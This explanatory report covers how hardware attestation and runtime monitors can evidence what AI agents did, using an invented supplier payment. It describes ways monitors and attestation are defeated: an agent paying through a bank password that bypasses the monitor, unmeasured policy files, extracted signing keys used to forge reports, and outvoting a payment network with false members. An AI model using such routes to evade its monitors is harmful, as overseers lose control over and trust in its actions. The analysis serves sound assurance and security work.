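# What runtime assurance and trusted execution can attest about the actions of AI agents

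## The claims that have to be supported when an agent acts

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal with little human intervention. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, manage servers and pay bills. The people affected usually cannot inspect the machine the agent ran on, but two families of techniques offer them some evidence about it. Trusted execution uses processor hardware to identify the software that ran. Runtime assurance uses monitoring programs to keep a running system within set limits, and provides a safe fallback if the system exceeds them.

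### Basic terms

Most current agents use a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes new input for the model. The study counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

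A tool call is a structured request by which an agent makes another program do something, such as send a payment or delete a file. The model produces the request and other software executes it, so a check can run before execution. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) treats tool calls as the main way in which agents affect the world. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. A company that automates its payments to save staff time has an obvious reason to skip this step.

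The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. In law, an "agent" is someone with the power to create legal relations between a principal and others, but the engineering definition of an AI agent does not require any legal authority to act (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. For sound modern hashing methods, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check whether they hold the same program.

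A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this document. The check does not show whether the document's contents are true.

To rely on a signature, the checker has to know who holds the key that made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, and in a certificate chain each certificate names the holder of the key that signed the next. The chain starts from a root key that the checker already trusts, such as a chip manufacturer's.

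A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that shields the code running in it from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. The platform hashes the code and configuration it loads there to produce a measurement, and can issue a signed statement of that measurement, called an attestation report. Phones already use TEEs to protect fingerprints and keys, as Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

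A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system while it runs and can block or change the system's actions, but only those that pass through the monitor. One kind, the guardrail, screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, often with a classifier that makes mistakes.

### An invented payment

Suppose a company uses a purchasing agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for €48,000 arrives from a supplier on the company's register, and the agent matches it to an order and issues a tool call to pay it. A runtime monitor checks the request against the payment policy, which allows up to €50,000 per payment to suppliers on the register. The payment meets both conditions, so the monitor lets the request through and the bank pays. The agent and monitor run in a TEE on a cloud provider's machine, and the company can produce an attestation report for them.

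The finance director wrote the payment policy, but a board resolution bars the director from committing the company to more than €25,000 alone. The monitor has no access to the resolution, which is in the board's minutes.

Someone who wants to know whether the payment was in order may be asking about any of five claims:

1. Software: the approved versions of the agent and the monitor ran.
2. Enforcement: the monitor applied the payment policy to what the agent did.
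3. Action: the agent made one payment of €48,000 to the account on the register, and no other.
4. Facts: the supplier was genuine, the account was the supplier's own, and the company owed the money.
5. Permission: someone entitled to permit the payment had permitted it.

Good evidence for one of these claims does not support the next, even partly, and small changes to the story show why.

If the attestation report is genuine and the measurement matches the approved software, a relying party, which decides what to do based on this check, has evidence that the remote system launched with that software in a genuine TEE. This wording follows *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), and it covers only the launch, which happens before the payment. If the agent also has a password for the bank's website, it can pay the invoice there without the monitor receiving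 the request. The measurement stays the same, so the claim about software is still true even though the claim about enforcement is false.

"The software" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of the trained model, the agent configured from it (its instructions and the tools it may use), the particular running process, and the delegation under which it acts. Two agents can share a model and behave quite differently because their instructions differ. A measurement may also leave out the agent altogether. In the design that Jin and colleagues tested, the TEE measures a public guardrail and the program around it, but not the developer's private agent, which is added afterwards.

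Now suppose every request does pass through the monitor. The connection to the bank drops before the agent gets confirmation, so it sends the payment again. The monitor approves both requests because each is for €48,000, each names a registered supplier, and the limit applies per payment. The monitor has enforced the policy correctly, but the company has paid twice, for a total of €96,000. An auditor who knew only that the policy was in force would have no reason to suspect a duplicate payment.

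Establishing that an agent took an action requires a record of what happened and a record that ties it to the right agent. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys, so a log can show that someone holding the key made a payment, but not which holder. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for agents on large computing clusters. It attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, whereas older methods attest only the code or the state of the machine.

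An accurate record of an action does not show that the facts behind it were true. Suppose a fraudster has talked a clerk into changing the supplier's account number on the register. The agent makes one payment of €48,000 to that account, exactly as its log shows, and the fraudster receives the money. A signature on the register entry would not have prevented this. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that outside sources sign the facts on which an agent's action depends. He concedes that the system can check whether a source signed a statement but not whether the statement is true.

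Finally, a payment can lack permission even when the supplier has delivered, the account is the supplier's own, and the sum is due. In a simple case, a junior clerk might use an administrator's password to raise the policy's limit from €5,000 to €50,000. The monitor would enforce that limit just as it would one set by someone with the authority to change it. The invented company's case is harder, because the finance director has power to commit the company but, on the face of the resolution, not to this amount when acting alone. Whether the payment binds the company anyway is a question of law that cannot be settled from the monitor's log.

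The claim about permission can also be true when the claim about software is false. For example, an outdated, unapproved version of the agent might pay a genuine invoice that the full board had voted to pay.

### Evidence, assurance, technical authorisation and authority

Much of the confusion about such cases comes from four words that people use loosely.

- Evidence is a record, observation or signed statement that bears on whether a claim is true.
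- Assurance is justified confidence in a specific claim, drawn from evidence that is both valid and applicable to the case at hand.
- Technical authorisation is a computer system's decision that a request satisfies its policy.
- Authority is the legal or institutional power to permit an action or to bind someone by it.

In the invoice example, the attestation report and the monitor's log are evidence. An auditor who has examined them and ruled out any other route to the bank may have assurance that the €50,000 limit governed the payment. The monitor's decision to let the request through was a technical authorisation. Authority is whatever power the board's resolution and the law gave the finance director.

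Evidence about an agent may no longer provide assurance once circumstances change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owners evaluated under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions. The agent's model, tools and credentials have not changed, and the evaluation results are still genuine, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. Shajari proposes that the system then narrow the agent's powers, for instance by requiring human approval.

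Technical authorisation and authority are harder to keep apart, because engineers often call technical authorisation "authority". Shajari uses "effective authority" for a state that software computes from evidence and policy, within a ceiling that the principal has declared. In this report's terms, that is a useful refinement of technical authorisation. But the software takes the ceiling as an input, and the doubt in the invoice example is whether the person who set it at €50,000 had the power to do so.

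Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, partly separates the questions by proposing a verdict with two parts. The first classifies the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, based on a signed record of it, and the second classifies the platform as attested, contested or expired, based on evidence from the hardware. All nine combinations can occur, and Sokolov says explicitly that a perfect result on either part leaves the other open. But "authorised" here means that the record shows a valid approval under the applicable policy. If the company's records treat the director's policy as a valid approval, the invoice is rated authorised and attested, the best verdict available, even though nobody has checked the board's resolution in the minutes.

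Ordinary access controls have the same limit. OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program restricted and revocable access to an account, defines delegation precisely in technical terms. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle whether a program the user has authorised deserves access when the platform objects. Blycha and colleagues argue more generally that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They are promoting their own legal registry and enforcement scheme, so they have an interest in the gap being large. But the distinction between technical authorisation and legal authority holds without the scheme, as a recent dispute between banks and their customers' agents makes fairly clear.

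### Who asks for proof

According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said between 13 and 20 October 2026 that they do not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and act there. Schwab's chief executive put the number of blocked attempts to move client money at 10 to 20 a week. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems, so the bank has no evidence of which software is acting. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that the bank also cannot tell whether the agent is following the customer's instructions. The bank has not permitted this access, but a banking source quoted in the article said nobody can simply call it unauthorised when the customer willingly handed over the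 password.

Banks have a financial motive for restricting agents as well as a security one. Agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest, which would cost three of the largest banks $47 billion a year, according to an economist's report cited in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Better proof alone might therefore not persuade banks to give agents access.

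Some banks rely on contract terms instead. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction that a customer's agent initiates as authorised by the customer, and JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 do much the same. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank, Citizens and PNC have made similar changes, and that the customer bears the loss even if someone hacks the agent. Such clauses are meant to settle who is responsible for a payment without any evidence about the software, the rules or the facts, so the invented company could not use them to find out whether its finance director had exceeded the board's limit.

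Counterparties such as banks and suppliers mainly want to know whether an instruction or payment will stand. Customers of an agent's developer tend to ask about software and enforcement. A user dealing with someone else's agent online cannot see whether the advertised guardrail is running, and the developer may have skipped or misconfigured it. Jin and colleagues set out to solve this problem.

Auditors need to know that a control worked throughout a period because the financial statements depend on it. Blycha and colleagues warn that if a company cannot say who answers for its agents' acts, auditors may be unable to rely on its controls, and insurers and lenders may refuse to deal with it. For the purchasing agent, an auditor would want the monitor's records for the year and the board's minutes.

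Courts examine an agent's actions after the event, when two sides disagree about what happened or what it means. A supplier might sue to enforce an order that an agent placed, or a company might try to recover a payment. A case can also be about the safeguards themselves. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring and misled the public about safety. In such a case, the parties have to prove which monitors ran and what they enforced.

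Regulators can require a company to suspend its agents' activity or a licence connected with that activity. The Paypers reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions in the banking dispute, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system to transact and who is liable when something goes wrong.

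## How a trusted execution environment identifies the software it runs

Attestation applies most directly to the claim about software, one of the five claims about the invented payment. The cloud provider's staff could have changed the software on the machine, so a remote party needs to check a signed measurement of that software.

Suppose the company's bank carries out the agent's payments only after such a check. The company runs the agent and the monitor in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. The cloud provider controls the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines and can ordinarily read and change anything inside them. SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the feature in enough detail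 to follow an attestation from beginning to end. All three work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they say clearly what the technology does not cover.

### From loading the code to the bank's decision

As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial contents, a separate processor on the AMD chip, the Secure Processor, hashes them page by page. (A page is a small block of memory.) Each new value takes in the value before it:

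Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The final value of D is the measurement. The same pages give a different measurement if the hypervisor loads them in a different order or at different addresses.

The measurement typically covers the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system and its start-up options, a small initial file system, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover disks that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. The company therefore has to put the agent and the monitor in the initial file system, or have the measured operating system check the disk that holds them against a hash included in the measurement. If the monitor reads its €50,000 limit from an unmeasured file, a clerk can raise the limit without changing the measurement.

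The bank now sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. Software in the virtual machine asks the Secure Processor for a report and includes the nonce in the request, which has room for 64 bytes of the software's choosing. The Secure Processor copies those bytes into the report. If the bank finds its nonce in the report, the Secure Processor must have signed the report after the bank created the nonce, so the report is not a copy of an old one.

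*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a general framework written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes two other ways to establish freshness. A signed timestamp works if the TEE has a trustworthy clock, but many TEEs don't contain one. Alternatively, a central service can send everyone a new identifier at intervals, and each report includes the latest one. With all of these methods, the measurement in the report still dates from the launch, which may have been weeks ago.

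The Secure Processor then signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the 64 bytes, firmware versions, a chip identifier, and settings such as whether debugging is on. The signing key is derived from the firmware version and secrets that AMD fused into the chip at manufacture. Each chip therefore has its own key, and a firmware update changes it.

To check the signature, the bank follows a certificate chain. AMD's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs the certificate of the individual chip's key. The bank needs its own stored copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one. It must also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. If these checks pass, the report came from genuine AMD hardware, unless someone has extracted the chip's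 key, as researchers have done on an older generation of AMD processors.

A genuine report can still describe the wrong software. Before deciding whether to make the payment, the bank has to check that the measurement matches the value it expects, that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the 64 bytes contain the right data.

If the measurement is wrong, the unapproved software has already been running by the time the bank finds out. Asad and colleagues describe an optional safeguard in which the company signs the expected measurement in advance and gives it to the hypervisor. The Secure Processor then completes the launch only if the actual measurement matches.

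### Why the verifier and the relying party are separate

So far the bank has done all the checking. Birkholz and colleagues, whose framework is also known as RFC 9334, divide the work into roles that different organisations can fill:

- The attester produces the report. In the example, this is the virtual machine together with the Secure Processor.
- The endorser vouches for the hardware. This is AMD, through its certificates.
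- The reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. This could be the company that publishes the monitor.
- The verifier appraises the report and issues a signed attestation result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide what to do. This is the bank.

One reason to separate the verifier from the relying party is that reports differ between manufacturers, and even between generations of AMD processors, which encode firmware versions differently. A verifier can handle these differences and issue results in a common format. The bank then needs to trust only the verifier's key instead of several manufacturers' keys, and it needs less code for reading complicated data from untrusted sources. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise reports itself in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, a draft from the same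 IETF working group.

A verifier checks whether a machine is in a known state, while a relying party decides whether to do something for it. Each follows a policy set by its own owner. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. Similarly, the bank could receive a perfect result for a monitor belonging to a business that has no account there.

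The messages can travel by two routes. In the framework's passport model, the company sends its report to the verifier, keeps the signed result, and shows it to the bank and anyone else who asks. In its background-check model, the company sends the report to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when the agent makes many payments, but the signed result can become outdated, so the bank has to limit how old a result it will accept.

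Either way, the bank depends on the verifier's competence and honesty. It can first ask the verifier to attest its own software, but then the bank has to do the work it wanted to avoid and appraise that report itself.

### What the verifier may infer

Jin and colleagues state the procedure formally. A public program f runs in a TEE on an input x and, if needed, a secret input s. It returns

r = f(x, s).

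The TEE records a measurement m of f when it loads the program. The program computes a commitment to its input and output,

d = Hash(x, r),

and the platform signs m and d together in the attestation report. The verifier receives x, r and the report, but not s. It checks the signature and the certificate chain, compares m with the measurement it expects for f, and hashes x and r to see whether the result equals d.

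For the payment, f is the monitor with its policy and the program around them, s is the company's private purchasing agent, x is the invoice, and r is the payment request. The formula contains no nonce, so the same report would pass again a month later if presented with the same invoice and request. The bank can prevent this by sending a nonce n and requiring Hash(n, x, r) instead, which fits within SEV-SNP's 64-byte limit.

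If all the checks succeed and nobody outside the platform can use the signing key, the verifier may conclude that the report came from a genuine TEE and that nobody has altered it. Jin and colleagues ran their system on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and explicitly assume that its hypervisor measures code correctly and protects the key.

The verifier may also conclude that the platform loaded f, but for this it needs to know which measurement f should give. The most reliable way to find out is to obtain the source code, build the program and calculate the measurement independently. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it gets the same file, byte for byte. Asad and colleagues list common causes of failure: a compiler that does not always give the same output, a library whose version the developer did not specify, or a timestamp inside the finished file.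 Any of these would make the bank's measurement differ from the company's, even if both started from the same source code.

Without a reproducible build, the bank has to get the expected measurement from someone else. If it gets the value from the company, a match shows only that the company is running the file it named. The bank could instead accept any software signed by a trusted developer. It would then not have to track every new version, but it would depend on the developer's judgement. Even a reproducible build helps only if someone has read the source, because a program with a hidden back door still has a valid measurement.

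Finally, the verifier may conclude that x and r are the real input and output of f. This depends on f's code computing the commitment from its actual input and output, because the platform signs whatever commitment the program gives it. Someone again has to read the code to confirm that it does. The conclusion also depends on f having no flaw that lets the secret part take over. For example, a purchasing agent that could run its own commands inside the TEE might obtain a report for a payment that the monitor had never checked. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions and cannot execute anything themselves.

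The report does not identify s, since m covers only f. If the bank wants to know which agent ran, the company has to include the agent in the measured software. The report also does not cover outside services. If f sends the invoice to a language model on another company's servers, the measured code can fix the address it contacts and require that company's certificate, but the bank still has to decide whether to trust the model's answer.

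### One report, altered in different places

Suppose the bank's verifier receives the following report. The values are invented and shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 7c41…e09a |
| Data from the program | 5d20…b3f7 |
| Debugging | off |
| Firmware version | 24 |
| Signature | 91fe…46c8 |

The verifier has built the monitor from its source code and also obtained 7c41…e09a. It has hashed its nonce, the invoice and the request to pay €48,000, and obtained 5d20…b3f7. It accepts firmware from version 22 onwards, and the signature leads back to AMD's root key. The report passes, and the next table shows what happens if someone interferes.

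| Interference | Result |
|---|---|
| Before launch, a clerk changes one digit of the limit in the measured policy, from €50,000 to €90,000 | The measurement is no longer 7c41…e09a |
| To hide this, the clerk changes the measurement in the signed report back to 7c41…e09a | The signature does not match the report |
| The clerk signs the altered report again with a different key | The certificate chain does not lead to AMD's root key |
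| After the report is complete, someone changes the request from €48,000 to €98,000 | The hash of nonce, invoice and request is no longer 5d20…b3f7 |
| Someone sends yesterday's report for the same invoice and request | The hash does not match, because the nonce is new |
| A fraudster changes the supplier's account number on the register before the agent reads it | Every check passes |

The last row describes the register fraud discussed earlier. Attestation cannot detect it because the register is ordinary data outside the measurement. Jin and colleagues altered the code, the report and the output of a working system, and verification detected every change.

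A mismatch does not show what changed, so the verifier cannot distinguish a fraudulent limit from a corrected spelling mistake. Each time the company updates the monitor, it must give the verifier a new expected measurement, or the bank will refuse legitimate payments.

### Six platforms compared

Other platforms use much the same procedure but isolate different things. Forough and colleagues describe Intel's SGX as the narrowest, because it protects only selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect whole virtual machines. A company can move an existing agent into a protected virtual machine with little rewriting, but this adds an operating system to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

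AWS's Nitro Enclaves offer attestation but may not qualify as TEEs. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain network with TEEs, argues that they don't, because they lack memory encryption and the hardware isolation that Intel and AMD provide. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes how an enclave requests a signed document with its measurements from the hypervisor. The signature's certificate chain ends at AWS's own root. The software vendor Anjuna lists what the measurements cover, including the access role of the rented server from which the customer started the enclave.

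| Platform | Isolated area | Measured contents | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of an application | Their initial code and data | A key on the machine, certified by Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its initial image, with separate registers for software that loads during start-up | A key on the machine, certified by Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its initial memory and processor state | The Secure Processor, with a key certified by AMD |
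| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The realm's initial contents and the platform's firmware | Keys on the chip, usually certified by its manufacturer, since Arm licenses the design |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine attached to a rented server | The image, kernel and application, and the server's access role and identifier | AWS's hypervisor, under AWS's root |
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | Memory and computation on the graphics processor | The processor's firmware and configuration, not the AI model | A key in the processor, certified by NVIDIA |

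The last row matters for companies that run their own language models, because large models usually run on graphics processors. Forough and colleagues point out that a TEE on the main processor cannot protect data in the graphics processor's memory. Such a company needs protection on both processors, and the verifier has to appraise both reports.

### When the cloud provider supplies the verifier or the firmware

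SEV-SNP's designers treated the hypervisor as hostile so that customers would not have to trust the cloud provider's software. Customers lose part of this benefit if the provider checks the attestation reports itself or supplies firmware that nobody else can examine.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, offers a verifier called Microsoft Azure Attestation, which appraises the hardware's report and issues a result signed by Microsoft. The Ritual employee calls it a black box, because a relying party that checks only this signature takes Microsoft's word that the appraisal happened and was correct. An intruder or dishonest insider who controlled the verifier could issue a passing result for a machine running altered software. RFC 9334 does not forbid this arrangement, since every relying party has to trust some verifier, but here the same company runs the machine and certifies it.

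Firmware whose source code is unpublished causes a similar problem, even when the customer uses an independent verifier. Google publishes the firmware files for its Intel-based virtual machines and signs their measurements, so a customer can confirm that a machine started with the file Google intended. According to the Ritual employee, however, Google has not published the source code and builds the files with internal tools that outsiders do not have, so a customer would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out what it does. The firmware starts before the customer's software and prepares the machine for it, so a back door in the firmware could defeat a monitor even if the monitor's own build is reproducible.

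Azure places a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's operating system. Intel's initial measurement covers this layer, which then manages the measurements of the customer's system. Microsoft has published this layer's source code, but customers have no reproducible build to check that the running program matches it. AWS has a comparable gap in NitroTPM, an attestation feature for its ordinary rented servers. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that two of the registers hold constant values so that AWS can update its early start-up code safely. A verifier therefore cannot use those registers to detect changes to that code.

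How much this matters depends on who is relying on the report. Jin and colleagues argue that trusting AWS is acceptable because the developer already uses it, so no additional auditor is needed. That is reasonable for the company in the example, which chose its cloud provider and has a contract with it. The bank didn't choose the provider and has no contract with it, so it has to trust one more organisation to be honest and competent.

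### A draft format for claims about AI agents

A bank that dealt with many companies' agents would want their reports in a common format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues) defines a general format for a set of attested claims about a device or other entity. The IETF has published it as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9711, but it contains no claims specific to AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes adding such claims.

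Their claims include hashes of the AI model and of the policy on what input the agent may receive, the identity of the agent's owner, and a list of the services the agent may call. For the purchasing agent, a token could name the company as owner and the bank's payment service as the only permitted service. Other claims identify the training data, specify how long the agent keeps data, or refer to a list of the software components it needs.

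Tokens can contain other tokens. In the arrangement Messous describes, the hardware measures the TEE and the TEE measures the agent, so the model's hash does not come from the agent. The platform's owner, the agent's operator and the model's developer can each sign their part, and a lead verifier can pass the parts to specialists. If any part fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole token unless the policy expressly allows an exception. If the agent uses a proprietary model over the internet, the token should carry an identifier that the verifier can match against a statement from the model's provider.

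The claims vary in strength because a TEE can hash a model file or a policy, but it cannot measure which data a developer used for training a year earlier or whether an operator will delete an invoice tomorrow. For claims that a TEE cannot measure, the signature shows only who made them. The list of permitted services does not stop the agent from calling others. The claims do not include the agent's instructions, although the draft mentions them as a possible future addition.

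Messous regards these claims as measurable and contrasts them with the more abstract ones that Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) in Agentic AI Systems*. The two sets differ less than he suggests, since his own list includes a "capabilities" entry that accepts any text.

Neither proposal is a standard. Huang and colleagues' draft has expired. Messous and his co-authors submitted theirs as individuals and intended it to be informational. Version 01, dated 23 February 2026, was due to expire on 27 August 2026, and there seems to be no later version.

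## Attacks on attestation hardware and the question of who holds the machine

An attestation report is good evidence only if nobody can use the signing key outside a genuine, intact processor. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four attacks that put this condition in doubt for Intel and AMD processors. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail require someone to attach a device inside the server. The fourth attack, on EPYC Milan, AMD's first processor generation with SEV-SNP, requires only control of the server's software.

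### What the researchers showed

The table's figures for WireTap and TEE.fail come from the Ritual employee's *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The price for Battering RAM comes from its inventors, as quoted in The Hacker News (2025). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive computer memory standards.

| Attack | Disclosed | Processors | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
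| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Access to the server, under $1,000 of equipment, under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to the server, a $50 device |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Access to the server, about $1,000 of equipment, about 15 minutes |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the server's software |

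Memory chips sit outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it stores there. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value under a given key. Someone who watches the encrypted memory change can therefore gradually match repeated values to their contents, although seeing it once reveals little.

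Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this weakness in WireTap and again in TEE.fail. Both times they obtained keys that sign Intel's attestation reports, the second time on fully updated machines. They then forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard verification procedure gave it the highest trust level. A bank that compared measurements would have rejected that report, but the researchers could just as easily have used the measurement the bank expected.

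The result for AMD was narrower. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how TEE.fail extracts a signing key on Intel's processors but defeats a feature that hides encrypted memory from observers on AMD's. The attack also affects companies that run their own language models. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads on NVIDIA's graphics processors without any TEE protection.

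Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead of only reading it. An earlier attack, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment to make two addresses refer to the same memory location, and AMD responded by adding a check for such duplicates at startup. The Battering RAM device passes this check because it behaves normally during startup. Its owner can later switch it to redirect protected addresses, which lets them corrupt encrypted data or restore old data.

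Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC 7413 processors without using any device. Each chip derives all its SEV-SNP signing keys from this secret seed. Other researchers had obtained such secrets in 2021 by disturbing the processor's power supply, but that required opening the machine. A cloud provider's administrator could carry out the new attack remotely.

### One stolen key and many false machines

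Reading one machine's memory exposes what that machine holds, such as the invoices of the companies that use it. A stolen signing key also harms people who have never used the machine. In the purchasing agent example, an employee who wanted to bypass the monitor could extract one server's signing key and run a modified monitor on an ordinary laptop. The employee could then sign a report containing the approved measurement, 7c41…e09a, and the correct hash of the bank's nonce, the invoice and the request. The bank's checks would all succeed, even though the approved monitor had never run.

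An attacker with one extracted key can forge reports for any number of machines. Suppose 20 companies each run the approved monitor on one machine, and a shared payment network releases a payment when more than half of its member machines approve it. An attacker buys one server, extracts its key and starts 21 copies of a modified monitor on ordinary rented computers. Each copy presents a report with the right measurement and a fresh nonce. If the network checks nothing else, the attacker now controls 21 of its 41 members and can release any payment.

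The network can prevent this by limiting the number of members per processor. AMD's certificates tie each signing key to one chip, and Intel's reports contain an identifier for the processor. If the network allows L members per processor and the attacker has keys from k processors, the attacker gets at most k × L false members, and needs

k × L > 20

to outvote the honest ones. With a limit of one, the attacker needs 21 processors. The network might prefer a limit of four, because cloud providers run several virtual machines on one processor, but then six processors would be enough. The limit therefore makes the attack more expensive without ruling it out, particularly as the attacker can reuse the equipment. The network also has to keep one count for all its verifiers. If ten verifiers each allowed one member per processor without comparing notes, they would together admit ten false members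 with the same key.

No limit of this kind protects a shared secret. If every member receives the key to the customers' account data, a single false member can expose it. WireTap demonstrated this on the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project that relies on SGX. The researchers joined with a forged report and received a secret seed that the network gives to its trusted members. As the Ritual employee points out, adding independent operators makes it easier to catch a wrong result but also adds people who could leak a secret.

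### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the physical attacks work. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks and that it had said so in 2021. It does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) on the newer attack, which affects its 4th and 5th generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6. AMD also announces no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

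Asad and colleagues explain that, in practice, this exclusion means trusting the company that runs the hypervisor, since it usually also owns the building and the server. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company's control of the hypervisor, but it depends on the company not to tamper with the hardware. Asad and colleagues conclude that the attacks confirm the decision to leave physical tampering out of the threat model. They are right that the manufacturers have not broken a promise, but the manufacturers promised less than many customers may assume. SecurityWeek, for example, describes these technologies as designed to protect data even from malicious insiders, but the threat model excludes physical tampering by an insider such as a technician with 15 minutes alone at the rack.

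The exclusion matters more to the bank than to the company, because the bank did not choose the provider. The company might even keep the server in its own office, which would give the party the bank wants to check unlimited time alone with the hardware.

Intel offers a partial remedy on 5th-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, where customers can turn on a mode that adds a cryptographic check to each small block of memory. Intel says this adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, in its technical paper, Intel rates the mode's protection of memory contents against physical tampering as only partial and lists no protection against an attacker who puts back old data. According to the Ritual employee, an update cannot repair the memory encryption itself, so existing processors will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

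### The dispute over EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin's attack needs no access to the hardware, so AMD cannot exclude it as a physical attack. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and can change the server's firmware, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand such an attacker. The dispute is about whether AMD has already fixed the problem.

AMD tried to make sure that a break-in to old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the chip starts from the root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

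s₂₅₅ = root seed, sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ)

Firmware version v receives only key material that the chip computes from sᵥ. Since the hash can't be reversed, an attacker who breaks into version 10 cannot work out the key for version 24. An attacker who has the root seed, however, can compute the key for every version. They can then sign a report as version 24 without running it, which defeats the bank's rule that the firmware must be version 22 or later.

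The attack has two stages. MilanLaunchy gives the attacker control of the Secure Processor through a flaw in the way the chip's permanent start-up code decrypts firmware, and BadFuse uses that control to extract the seed. Shen and Qin told AMD about MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026 and about BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD told them that its internal expert saw no need for action on BadFuse, because an attacker must carry out MilanLaunchy first. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on later firmware.

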